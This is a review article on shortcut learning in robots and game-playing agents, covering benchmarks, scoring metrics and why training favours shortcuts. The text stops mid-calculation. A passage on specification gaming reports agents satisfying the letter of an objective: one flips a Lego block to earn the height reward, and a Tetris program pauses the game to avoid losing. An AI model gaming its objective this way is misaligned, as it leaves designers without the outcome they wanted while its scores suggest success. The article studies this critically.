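# Shortcut learning in agents that score well on narrow benchmarks

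## What is a shortcut, and what would count as adapting?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a learning system to settle on a rule that works on its training and test tasks but fails when those tasks change. Much of the early research concerned programs that label images or text, but agents have the same problem. An agent observes a situation, acts on it and sees what follows. It may play a video game, solve a physics puzzle, move a robot arm or, if it runs on a language model, operate software. Developers usually judge an agent by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for counting successes. A high score may mean that the agent can work out what each task requires, or that it could succeed on the benchmark without doing so.

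### A robot and a cup

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup. Before each of a hundred attempts, someone places the cup on a marked spot, missing by up to 2 cm. The gripper can grasp the cup even when it arrives 3 cm off centre. The robot has learned one movement, a reach to the mark, and repeats it every time. It scores 100% because the cup is always within the gripper's tolerance.

The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next movement from what it observes. In most current systems, this rule is a trained neural network. A rollout is one run of the policy, from start to success or failure, and the trajectory is the path the arm takes during that run. The object configuration is which objects are on the table and where they stand at the start. In these terms, the robot's policy produces the same trajectory in every rollout, whatever the object configuration, and the benchmark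 happens to contain only configurations for which that trajectory is good enough.

Now repaint the cup. The robot still scores 100%. Move the cup to the far side of the table, and it scores 0%.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) call these two kinds of change *nuisance* and *counterfactual*. If a\*(s, ℓ) is the action that a scene s and an instruction ℓ require, a nuisance change leaves a\* the same and a counterfactual change alters it. How different the scene looks does not affect which kind of change it is. For this gripper, sliding the cup 1 cm off the mark is a nuisance change and sliding it 40 cm is a counterfactual one. The boundary would be different for a narrower gripper.

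Adaptation, then, is choosing a different action because the task now requires it. The repainted cup provides no evidence of it at all: a robot with its camera unplugged would pass that test perfectly. This is easy to miss when researchers average many kinds of change into one robustness figure. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, designed a score that closes the loophole. They edit a robot's inputs in both ways and measure two quantities, each cut off to lie between 0 and 1. R is how far the policy's action moves when it should stay put, and S is the fraction of the required change in action that the policy actually makes. The score is the harmonic mean of S and 1 − R:

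score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + (1 − R))

The fixed reach has R = 0, which is ideal, but it also has S = 0, so it scores zero. A policy that reacts fully to every change has S = 1 and R = 1, and also scores zero. Even a small R doesn't show that a policy acts correctly. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) points out, about a similar measure, that a policy can give the same action before and after a nuisance change and be wrong both times.

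Real robots tend to fail less crudely than the one with the cup. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When told to put a plate on a cabinet, it could cleanly grasp a bowl and put that there instead, as in its training demonstrations. The arm followed a target object by sight when the experimenters shifted it by 10 cm, but when they swapped two objects, it often went for whichever one was now in the familiar place. In all nine trials that combined a swap with a shift, it tracked the wrong object to its new position. The policy was plainly using its camera and adjusted its movements well, but it did not adjust its choice of what to pick up.

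### The standard definition

Most of this literature goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but do not transfer to harder conditions. It identifies them by narrowing the set of all possible rules level by level. In its toy example, a network must tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The table compares the paper's levels with the cup example.

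| Level of rule | Stars and moons | The cup |
|---|---|---|
| Fails even in training | "Star" whenever a white pixel appears (both shapes have them) | Reach to a random spot |
| Fits the training examples only | Remember each training picture | Store one reach per training placement, and do nothing for any other |
| Also passes the usual test | Go by location, or count white pixels (moons are smaller) | Reach to the mark |
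| Also holds when conditions change | Go by shape | Find the cup, then reach to it |

The usual test uses fresh examples from the same source as the training data, which statisticians call independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. On these examples, classifying the stars and moons by shape, pixel count or location gives the same answers. Only examples from a different distribution (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d.) can separate the three rules. Randomising the size of the shapes makes pixel count unreliable, and moving them around does the same for location. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained had learned location, and its performance fell to chance once they controlled for it. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that people intended the network to use shape.

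Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by seeing subtle differences in colour, even though rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent colour sense vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. Their maze scores were real, but measured smell rather than the colour vision the experimenters cared about. The story comes from a personal communication in the early 1990s, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

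*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formally defines a shortcut for robots that take instructions. Let T be the task in the instruction, U the visual information needed to carry it out, Z an irrelevant visual cue and A the action. The intended policy is π(A | U, T), and the shortcut policy is π(A | U, Z), which uses the cue instead of the instruction. If each task always appears with its own cue in training (say, cups on a blue cloth and plates on a white one), the two policies behave identically on those pairings. The test pairs the instruction for one task with the cue for the other and counts how often the robot attempts the cue's task. This count is more informative than a failure rate, which would also include failures caused by clumsiness.

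### Overfitting, heuristics and cheating

Overfitting in the strict sense, the second row of the table, means learning a rule that works on the training examples but fails on fresh ones of the same kind. More test data of the same kind will expose overfitting but not a shortcut, which would succeed on another thousand cups on the mark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of unfamiliar games, uses the term more loosely, applying the phrase "memorization shortcuts" to overfit models that pass a test because its items closely resemble the training data.

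A sound heuristic also ignores part of the available evidence, and often it should. Someone recognising a cup, for example, can disregard where it stands in the picture. Multiple-choice exams are a good test case because language models can often pick the right answer without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) tests whether this success comes from a shortcut, whereas critics usually assume it does. A model answers from the choices alone and then guesses the question, and a second model judges whether the guess matches. If it does, the first model has in effect reconstructed the question and answered it, which is mostly harmless. If it does not, the first model probably relied on some superficial feature of the choices.

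Whether a rule is sound also depends on the job. On a factory line where a machine sets every cup on the same spot, always reaching for that spot is good engineering, and a camera would add another part that could fail.

Cheating is harder to separate from shortcut learning, partly because some researchers use the same term for both. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In its main example, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over. Geirhos and colleagues count such cases as shortcuts too, including a Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing. A useful difference is that the Lego agent never achieved what its designers wanted, even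 on the original task, whereas the cup robot picks up the cup and fails only later, when the cup moves. Both agents could behave this way without any information that a move was forbidden. In *deliberate* cheating, the agent has that information and makes the move anyway, like a student who copies another's homework.

### Chollet's account of intelligence

Moving the cup is a better test than repainting it, but a shortcut could still pass. Someone could store a separate reach for every square centimetre of the table, a few thousand in all, and have the robot use whichever lies nearest to the cup. The arm would then go where the cup is. The robot would adapt in the narrow sense, because it would choose different actions when the task required them, but it would fail in a different kitchen.

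In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) built a theory around cases like this. He argues that, given unlimited training data, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one can "solve" any video game. Its developers have supplied the skill through data, as the makers of a chess program might supply it through built-in knowledge, and the skill is little evidence of how the system would deal with anything new.

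He therefore grades generalisation by how new the situation is. *Local generalisation* means handling new cases from a known range after training on many examples from across it. A program that sorts unseen photographs into cats and dogs does this, and so does the table of stored reaches. *Broad generalisation* means handling a wide category of tasks without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. His example is a robot that walks into a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. *Extreme generalisation* means handling tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, and living things were the only example he knew of.

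It also matters whether the situation is new to the agent's developers. If the robot's developers knew that the testers would move the cup and prepared for it, the robot's success partly reflects the developers' foresight. Chollet uses the term *developer-aware generalisation* for the stricter standard, which requires the task to be new to the developers as well. In practice, testers enforce this standard with held-out tasks, which they keep from both the agent and its developers until the test.

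Intelligence, on this account, is efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters, the contribution of a task is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

where priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty has an exact definition. Let H(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and H(x | y) the same length when y comes free. Then

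generalisation difficulty = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)

where "solution" is the shortest program that does well enough in the test and "training solution" is the shortest one that was perfect in training. It is the share of the needed program that the simplest successful habit does not already supply. In the original cup benchmark, the training solution is "go to the mark", and that also passes the test, so the difficulty is zero. A perfect score there adds nothing to the robot's intelligence, whatever its skill. With the cup anywhere on the table, the solution has to include a way of finding cups, hardly any of which is in "go to the mark", and the difficulty comes close to 1. Nobody can compute shortest programs in general, so the formula serves more as a guide to designing tests than as a measuring device.

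Chollet's 2019 judgement that deep-learning systems could generalise only locally is now dated. *ARC-AGI-3*, which he also worked on, credits recent reasoning models with some ability to adapt to tasks further from their training. It also measures efficiency by the number of actions an agent needs in a new game.

Chollet's definition has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests in this tradition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet himself denies having found the one true definition and says the choice of which tasks count is subjective. The definition of "intelligence" matters little for the study of shortcuts. The practical lesson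 is that a score means little until one knows what the agent and the people who built it had already seen.

### Who decides what was intended?

The definition of a shortcut depends on the intended solution, which Geirhos and colleagues admit is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". In practice, the benchmark's designers decide which solution is intended, and human judges often apply their decision.

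In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI models solved puzzles using the intended rules. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers how the first grid of each pair turns into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle tests a simple idea such as "inside and outside". The researchers asked three models for both the finished grid and the rule in words, then compared the rules with those the puzzle designers had written down. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the middle colour of a strip. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted every example and gave the right answer, but only because the model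 received the colours as arbitrary numbers.

Beger and colleagues label such a rule "correct-unintended", and they do not count it as an error. OpenAI's o3 got about 76% of the grids right, against 73% for people, but about 27% of its correct grids rested on unintended or wrong rules, compared with about 7% for people. The gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain. People saw the grids as pictures while the models received them as numbers, and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the human rules behind correct answers. When four judges sorted the same sample of rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. Newer models have since replaced the three that were tested.

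Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, examined the internal states of newer models instead. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts and found that these states group puzzles by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, even where the scenes and exact rules differ. That suggests the models have stable abstractions and not just surface patterns, although the grouping does not prove that a model relies on it for its answers. The groups did not mainly follow the designers' concepts, so a model may have a general idea that differs from the one the benchmark's designers had in mind.

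The best model in that study got about 63% of single grids right, but every model solved all ten test grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Such inconsistency is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it isn't proof. A solver with exactly the right rule and a 5% chance of error on each grid would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

An unintended solution is sometimes a good one. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, the move by Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and proved pivotal in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Both solutions were unexpected, and they place the two on a spectrum, saying they have no objective way to draw a line between them. The clear cases differ in whether the designers got the outcome they wanted, as AlphaGo's did when it won and the Lego designers did not when the block was flipped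 instead of stacked. The intention that matters here concerns the outcome, so the method can be strange. Beger and colleagues agree that non-human reasoning is sometimes desirable, such as when finding new patterns in protein sequences.

Researchers have not settled whether the definition of a shortcut should depend on the method used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, found that most authors use the terms informally, and it treats a shortcut as reliance on unintended features. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no unified formal definition and adds that a shortcut should be easy to learn. Under the survey's wording, an odd rule that never failed anywhere could still be a shortcut, whereas Geirhos and colleagues require a shortcut to fail when conditions change. Their version is easier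 to apply to agents because it can be tested by experiment, without deciding what was intended. If the colours are recoded with different numbers, Claude's rule for the strip can start giving wrong answers, while "take the middle one" still works.

The experiment is fair only if the tester specifies beforehand which changes the intended solution should handle, because every agent fails under some change. If the cup is on the floor, beyond the arm's reach, a policy that repeats a fixed reach will fail, but so will one that locates the cup accurately. A tester who chooses the change after watching the robot can therefore make any policy look like a shortcut.

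## How far can an agent get by repeating actions that worked before?

To measure what repetition alone can achieve, researchers need many versions of the same task and a way to replay a stored action on all of them with little computation. Simulated physics puzzles provide both. *PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of such puzzles and tested agents on it, including one that only repeats what worked in training.

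### The puzzles

A PHYRE puzzle is a flat scene of balls, bars and jars, with gravity and a little friction. The agent has to make two objects, such as a green ball and a purple wall, touch for at least three seconds. Its only move is to add a ball, choosing the position and size, before the simulation runs. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the agent may try again, up to 100 times. The simulation has no randomness, so the same ball in the same puzzle always has the same effect.

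The benchmark has an easier tier, PHYRE-B, in which the agent adds one ball, and a harder tier, PHYRE-2B, in which it adds two. Each tier has 25 task templates, with 100 tasks per template. Tasks from the same template share a goal and structure, but their objects start in different positions. In the *within-template* test, the agent trains on some tasks from every template and then attempts the rest. In the *cross-template* test, it attempts tasks from templates it didn't see in training.

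Repeating an action can work within a template for the same reason it worked for the cup robot. A ball that lands slightly off its ideal spot may still knock the green ball over the edge, so the same action can solve two tasks whose objects differ only a little. Bakhtin and colleagues tried to avoid templates with a "master solution" that solves nearly every task in the template. They checked by sampling a million random actions and counting how many of a template's tasks each one solved. They concede that it is nearly impossible to stop tasks in the same template from sharing solutions.

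### The memorising agent

The repeating agent, which the paper abbreviates to MEM, works as follows:

1. It generates 10,000 random balls, each with its own position and size.
2. It simulates every ball in every training task and records which tasks the ball solves.
3. It ranks the balls by the share of training tasks that each one solved.
4. In the test, it tries the balls in that order until one works or it runs out of attempts.

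Suppose a large ball at the top left solves 300 of 2,000 training tasks (15%) and a small ball in the middle solves 120 (6%). The agent ranks actions by these success rates, so it tries the large ball before the small one. In the cross-template test, it uses the same ranking for every task and ignores the scene. In the within-template test, the experimenters tell it which template each task comes from, and it uses a separate ranking for each template.

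The researchers compared the memorising agent with an agent that picks balls at random and with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the scene and a candidate ball and estimates whether the ball will solve the task. The DQN ranks the same 10,000 balls as the memorising agent, but it works out a new order for each scene instead of using one set before it sees the task. Both trained agents also have a version that keeps learning during the test from the tasks it has already attempted.

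### Counting attempts

Bakhtin and colleagues score agents with a measure called AUCCESS, which gives more credit for early success. Let s_k be the percentage of test tasks that the agent has solved after at most k attempts. Then

AUCCESS = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k, with w_k = log(k + 1) − log(k)

where both sums run from k = 1 to k = 100. The weights add up to log 101, because all the terms in between cancel. The first attempt carries log 2 / log 101, or about 15% of the total weight, and the hundredth carries about 0.2%.

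An agent that solves half the tasks at its first attempt and no more afterwards has s_k = 50 for every k, so it scores 50. Now take an agent that solves nothing in nine attempts and everything on the tenth. Its s_k is 0 up to k = 9 and 100 from there on, so it scores

100 × (log 101 − log 10) / log 101 ≈ 50.1

An agent could get an AUCCESS score of 50 with a stored answer that happens to fit half the tasks, while an agent that always finds the answer after some searching could get 50.1. Because AUCCESS alone doesn't distinguish these agents, it helps to also look at the percentage of tasks solved after a fixed number of attempts.

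### What repetition achieved

Bakhtin and colleagues report these AUCCESS scores as averages over ten splits of the tasks. They give no separate scores for continued learning within templates because it brought no improvement there.

| Agent | One ball, within templates | One ball, across templates | Two balls, within templates | Two balls, across templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
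| Memorising | 2.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Memorising, keeps learning | – | 22.8 | – | 4.9 |
| DQN | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| DQN, keeps learning | – | 56.2 | – | 39.6 |

On new templates with one ball, the memorising agent solved 15% of the tasks within ten attempts by blindly repeating stored actions, against 7% for the random agent. It beat the random agent in all ten splits. Some placements are evidently useful in many different puzzles. Adding a second ball removes most of the advantage, because six numbers in a stored action then have to be right instead of three.

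The within-template score of 2.4 is strange. It is far below the random agent's 13.7, although the memorising agent has more information here than in the cross-template test. The score was about as low in every split, so bad luck can't explain it. The paper's text also says the within-template setting is much easier for all the non-random agents, which contradicts its own table. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (Girdhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) repeats the figure without comment. Near-identical balls at the top of a list could waste many attempts, but pooling the agent's 25 lists into one would probably have given a score nearer 18.5. A fault in the code or the reporting seems more likely than a real effect. If so, the 2.4 is not evidence of how well repetition works within a template, where it should work best.

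The DQN solved 81% of tasks from familiar templates within ten attempts, but only 35% of tasks from new ones. A network that had learned a separate trick for each template would probably show roughly this gap. In another test, the DQN could learn from up to 100 attempts at each task before moving on to the next. This raised its cross-template AUCCESS from 36.8 to 56.2, though the templates were no longer entirely new to it by then.

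An agent that can predict how a ball will move has less need for shortcuts, so Girdhar and colleagues trained one network to predict how a scene unfolds and a second to judge from the prediction whether the right objects would touch. Their agent ran 1,000 candidate balls through the prediction and tried the most promising first. With the real simulator in place of the predictor, the agent came close to the best possible within-template score. With the learned predictor, the within-template score rose from 76.7 to 80.0, while the cross-template score barely changed (40.7 without prediction and 40.3 with it). On new templates, the predicted motion looked realistic but was not accurate enough to pick out the right ball, because a few pixels can decide whether a ball knocks another off a ledge or misses it. What the network learned about motion was therefore partly specific to its training templates.

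Later methods did better within templates than across them. The survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) lists their scores. With one ball, the best scores were 86 within templates and 56 across them, and the second-best score across templates was 42. With two balls, the best scores were 77 within templates and 24 across them.

### Angry Birds with the physics held constant

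An agent may also score poorly across templates because its training didn't cover the physics needed in the test. Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021), in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence*, point out that PHYRE's splits don't guarantee this coverage. If the test puzzle involves a lever and no training puzzle does, an agent may fail without having taken any shortcut. They also object that PHYRE demands precision. Even a player who knows the right idea usually needs several tries to place the ball, so a failure may come from imprecise placement.

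The researchers designed Phy-Q to avoid both problems. It uses a research copy of *Angry Birds*, a video game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They wrote 75 level templates by hand and generated 100 levels from each. They grouped the templates into 15 scenarios, and the player can solve every template in a scenario using the same physical rule. In the rolling scenario, for example, the player must roll the bird down a ramp into the pig in one template and roll a round block along a flat surface in another. A built-in aid plans the bird's flight, so choosing the right target matters more than aiming precisely.

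Xue and colleagues use Chollet's terms for their two tests. For local generalisation, a learning agent trains on 80% of a template's levels and plays the rest. For broad generalisation, it trains on some of a scenario's templates and plays others from the same scenario. In both tests, the agent could have learned the rule it needs from its training levels, so a failure is better evidence that it did not learn the rule.

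The four learning agents were all variants of the deep Q-network. The two that received a list of objects and their outlines passed about 33% of levels in the local test, and the two that received screenshots passed about 24%. In the broad test, all four passed between 9% and 14%.

Human volunteers passed almost every level within five attempts and needed 1.86 attempts on average. They had a lifetime's experience of falling and rolling objects, though they were not experienced players of the game. They could also retry a level, whereas each learning agent had only one attempt. The human figures are therefore a target for the agents, not a measurement of how well people generalise from the same training.

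### Why hand-written rules carried over

The researchers also tested four heuristic agents, which follow hand-written rules, from an annual Angry Birds competition for AI. Three of them, Bambirds, Eagle's Wing and Datalab, were former champions. In the local test they passed only 14% or 15% of levels, around half the learners' rate. In the broad test they passed almost twice as many levels as the learners.

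The agents did well in scenarios that suited their rules. Datalab and Eagle's Wing have a rule for shooting at round objects, and they did best of all the agents in the rolling scenario. Bambirds analyses where blocks and pigs are relative to each other and has a rule for hitting blocks that protect a pig. It did best at clearing paths and at making objects fall on pigs.

A rule like "hit the round block" ignores most of the scene, as a shortcut does. But it uses the property that makes the plan work, and a round block still rolls when a level designer moves it. A network trained on a few layouts can instead learn slingshot positions that happen to succeed in those layouts. Xue and colleagues suspect something like this, although pass rates alone can't show what a network relies on. The developers of the heuristic agents had not seen the Phy-Q levels either, so their rules met Chollet's stricter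 requirement that the task be new to the developers. Much of the credit belongs to those developers, since they, not the programs, came up with the rules.

The fourth program, Pig Shooter, picks a pig at random and fires straight at it. Averaged over all 15 scenarios, it beat every learning agent in the broad test. But its rule is a shortcut for the game as a whole. It is sound for the two scenarios that require only hitting the pig directly, once or several times. Without those two scenarios, Pig Shooter does worse than an agent that fires at random.

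These two easy scenarios also make the champions look better than they are. Xue and colleagues exclude them from the final Phy-Q score. The score measures how far an agent's pass rate is from the human average in each scenario, in human standard deviations, and is rescaled so that random play scores 0 and people score 100. Bambirds scored 14, Eagle's Wing 12, Datalab 7 and Pig Shooter −2. Two of the learning agents scored higher than Datalab. Hand-written rules carried over better where they covered the physics being tested, but every agent scored far below people.

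### Models that arrive with general knowledge

The agents described so far had only what they learned from their training levels or what their developers built in. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, are trained on a great deal of writing about physics before they see a puzzle. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of these models on PHYRE and five other simulated environments without further training.

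In a test on PHYRE, models chose from 125 possible moves, combining 25 grid cells with five ball sizes, and had ten attempts at each task. The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 2.9% of tasks at the first attempt and 23.1% within ten. Random choice solved 1.1% and 7.6%, and several models did about as badly. The grid makes these numbers hard to compare with the earlier results. PHYRE allows one-ball tasks that take a random agent up to 10,000 attempts on average, so the 125 moves may not include a solution for some tasks.

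The pool results are a much clearer case of repetition. For each shot, the model chose one of three speeds and one of nine spots to strike on the cue ball, and it had up to 15 shots. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model, succeeded every time and needed 7.5 shots on average, against 12.3 for a human player. Xu and colleagues call the 100% success rate misleading. They found that the model kept hitting the ball at full power along the most direct line to a pocket. It didn't use spin to control where the cue ball would stop, which is a large part of real pool. The layouts were simple and the simulation had no randomness, so a shot that worked once kept working.

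The same model scored 8% on *Cut the Rope*, a game that depends on timing, while random moves scored 11%. The best model on PHYRE, o3, scored 26% at pool, where random shots scored 48%. Ranking the models by their pool results would put a model that repeated the same shot first and o3 near the bottom.

Other high scores in DeepPHY also need to be compared with chance. In the I-PHYRE puzzles, the agent removes blocks at chosen moments so that balls fall into a pit. The model o3 solved 82% of these puzzles within ten attempts, while random removals solved 62.5%.

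Some models repeated themselves even when it didn't help. In one task with a simulated robot arm, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 predicted on its first, fifth and twelfth attempts that the arm would move towards a green object. It sent identical commands on the first and fifth attempts, and the command on the twelfth differed in only one of six numbers. This fault differs from a shortcut, which has to succeed on the original benchmark.

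*Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability ...?* (Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein, 2026) reports the same fault in models playing *The Incredible Machine 2*, a 1990s game about building contraptions from objects such as balls and ropes. The paper's benchmark, VLATIM, has five parts, which range from recognising objects to solving whole puzzles with a mouse. None of the five models tested solved any of the six whole puzzles. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, often got stuck repeating the same thought and the same click. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes reasoned that it should correct itself, then clicked on the same coordinates again.

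On the easier parts of VLATIM, Gemini scored 78 out of 100 on questions about objects and their properties, but only 6 on moving, placing and turning them. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini showed a similar pattern. Both made sensible plans but missed their targets with the mouse. Qwen2.5-VL and a related model trained to operate software could click accurately but planned poorly. A score of zero on whole puzzles is therefore weak evidence about whether the better planners understood the physics. The study also has no human comparison and left out the larger models of the time, so it doesn't show what the best models of 2026 can do.

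### Storing a method instead of an action

In *ICPRL*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026), a team that included most of the DeepPHY group, trained a vision-language model for such puzzles. They trained it on long records of its own attempts so that it would learn to use earlier failures when choosing its next move. A separate model, trained on only two of the environments, predicted whether a proposed move would succeed. Together, the models solved 93.3% of the I-PHYRE puzzles and reached 71.0% at pool, which neither model had trained on.

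A high score on pool can't show whether a system has learned physics or is repeating a shot that happened to work, because GPT-4o-mini had scored 100% by repeating one shot. The researchers nonetheless treat their system's pool score, which is well above o3's 26% and the 48% for random shots, as evidence that it picks up the physics of an unfamiliar environment by interacting with it. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about learning by interaction. Their models improved on the task they practised but did not reliably carry the improvement over to related tasks, even when the tasks looked alike and obeyed the same physical principles.

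The strongest recent results come from agents that write down what they learn. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduces Interphyre, a harder set of puzzles built on PHYRE, in which a language model can inspect the scene, run trial simulations and intervene in them. After each batch, a language model condenses the successful and failed attempts into short notes. The agent receives the most useful notes with its next puzzles, and the underlying model never changes. For the final test, the researchers freeze the notes and use new versions of the puzzles.

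On the two hardest levels, models solved almost no puzzles when they had to answer without this process. With it, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 83% and 96%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 100% and 76%. These figures count puzzles solved within a limited number of turns, including trial simulations, so they are not comparable with AUCCESS. Interphyre makes experimenting part of the task, whereas Bakhtin and colleagues discouraged agents from consulting the real simulator before submitting an attempt, because agents could then search for a solution without understanding the puzzle.

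This agent also reuses what worked before, but it stores notes, whereas the memorising agent in PHYRE would keep the exact ball that won. One note that Chandra and colleagues print, from a level with a catapult, records that the shot's distance depends mainly on the drop height, and that changing the height by 0.25 moves the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units. The note's advice is to start at a height of −0.5 and, if the shot goes too far, narrow the range by repeated halving. The starting height may be useless in another puzzle, but the search method can still help when the target moves.

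Such notes helped the agent on a level it had not practiced. It solved 11% of the catapult puzzles when it started each one afresh, and 44% when it had notes from easier levels only.

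## Why does training leave an agent with a shortcut?

Most training methods adjust a network until it does well on the training tasks, whether it has learned a method that will carry over to new tasks or is only repeating actions that worked before. Several things make a shortcut the likely result, some in the data and others in how the agent behaves and what it has already learned.

### Several rules fit the same demonstrations

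Most robot policies learn by imitation. People guide an arm through each task many times, and training adjusts the network until it can predict the recorded movements. If the cup always stands near its mark in the recordings, a policy that looks for the cup and one that always reaches to the mark will predict nearly the same movements. The recordings therefore don't determine which policy the robot learns, a problem researchers call *underspecification*.

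Chen and colleagues make the argument precise with conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain one thing remains to someone who knows another. For a task T and an instruction ℓ, it is

H(T | ℓ) = − Σ p(T, ℓ) log₂ p(T | ℓ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of task and instruction. With ten equally common tasks, someone who hasn't heard the instruction is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits uncertain about the task. If each instruction goes with only one task, hearing it removes all the uncertainty, and H(T | ℓ) = 0.

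That is harmless by itself, since an instruction is supposed to identify the task. But the demonstrations of each task also follow nearly the same path. Objects start in nearly the same places, and successful attempts tend to resemble one another, as Liu and colleagues note. The instruction therefore determines nearly the whole movement as well as the task. A *grounded* policy, which finds the named object in the scene and moves to it, fits such data. So does a *lookup* policy, which finds the most similar training instruction and repeats the movement paired with it.

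Chen and colleagues show this for flow matching, the training method behind both models they studied. It works as follows:

1. Take a demonstrated movement a and some random noise a₀ of the same size.
2. Mix them into a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + ta, with t between 0 and 1.
3. Give the network the mixture, t, the scene s and the instruction ℓ, and have it predict a − a₀.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error of its prediction.

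The best prediction is the average of a − a₀ given all the network's inputs. If the instruction nearly determines a, this average hardly changes when the network ignores the scene, so using the scene barely lowers the training loss.

The cup example shows roughly how large this incentive is. If the cup's position varies only from left to right and every position in its range is equally likely, always reaching for the middle gives an average squared error of the range's width squared, divided by 12. That is 4²/12 ≈ 1.3 cm² for a cup within 2 cm of the mark and 80²/12 ≈ 533 cm² for a cup anywhere along an 80 cm table, so the incentive to look is 400 times as large in the second case. The small incentive in the first case is to make small corrections, which may be why π0.5 could follow an object that had moved 10 cm and still go for the wrong object.

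The scene can also make the instruction unnecessary. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that people usually record one task many times in one setting, so a cabinet in view nearly always means "open the cabinet". If v is the camera image, the information that the instruction and the action share beyond what the image reveals is

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

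When the image gives away the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is 0, and reading the instruction cannot improve the prediction at all.

To see how well a policy could perform this way, the researchers trained a vision-language-action model without instructions. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of household tasks, and compared the model's success rates with those of a model trained with instructions.

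| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene goes with one task. In Goal, ten tasks share a scene, and 9.8% is about what a robot would score by guessing which of the ten was wanted. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports a similar result from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark where the scene identifies the task. Removing the instructions raised success by about 2.7 points.

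These experiments show that the shortcut is available, but not that a policy trained with instructions takes it. As *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) points out, a rollout can succeed whether the policy follows the instruction or infers the task from the scene. The shortcut is also less complete in more varied data. On two large collections of real robot recordings, Lian and colleagues' model had a training error of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these errors comparable, but the instructions evidently still helped.

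Underspecification also does not predict *which* shortcut a policy will learn. When the scene and the instruction both identify the task, a policy could rely on either. In Chen and colleagues' tests, changing the instruction often made π0.5 carry out a different familiar task, which suggests that it does not simply ignore language.

### Backgrounds that give the task away

Robot developers hoped that very large datasets would solve this problem. The best known is Open X-Embodiment, which pools over a million recorded episodes from many separate projects. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found that only 165 of 182,158 tasks occur in more than one. The scenes overlap just as little, so the table or the camera angle can reveal which sub-dataset a picture comes from, and with it the likely task. When the researchers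 told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a coke can, which is a task from a different sub-dataset.

Xing and colleagues measure how much an irrelevant feature v, such as the background, reveals about a relevant one u, such as the task. They use mutual information:

I(u; v) = Σ p(u, v) log₂ [p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v))]

Suppose half the demonstrations show cups, always on a blue cloth, and half show plates, always on a white one. Each of the two combinations has probability 1/2, so

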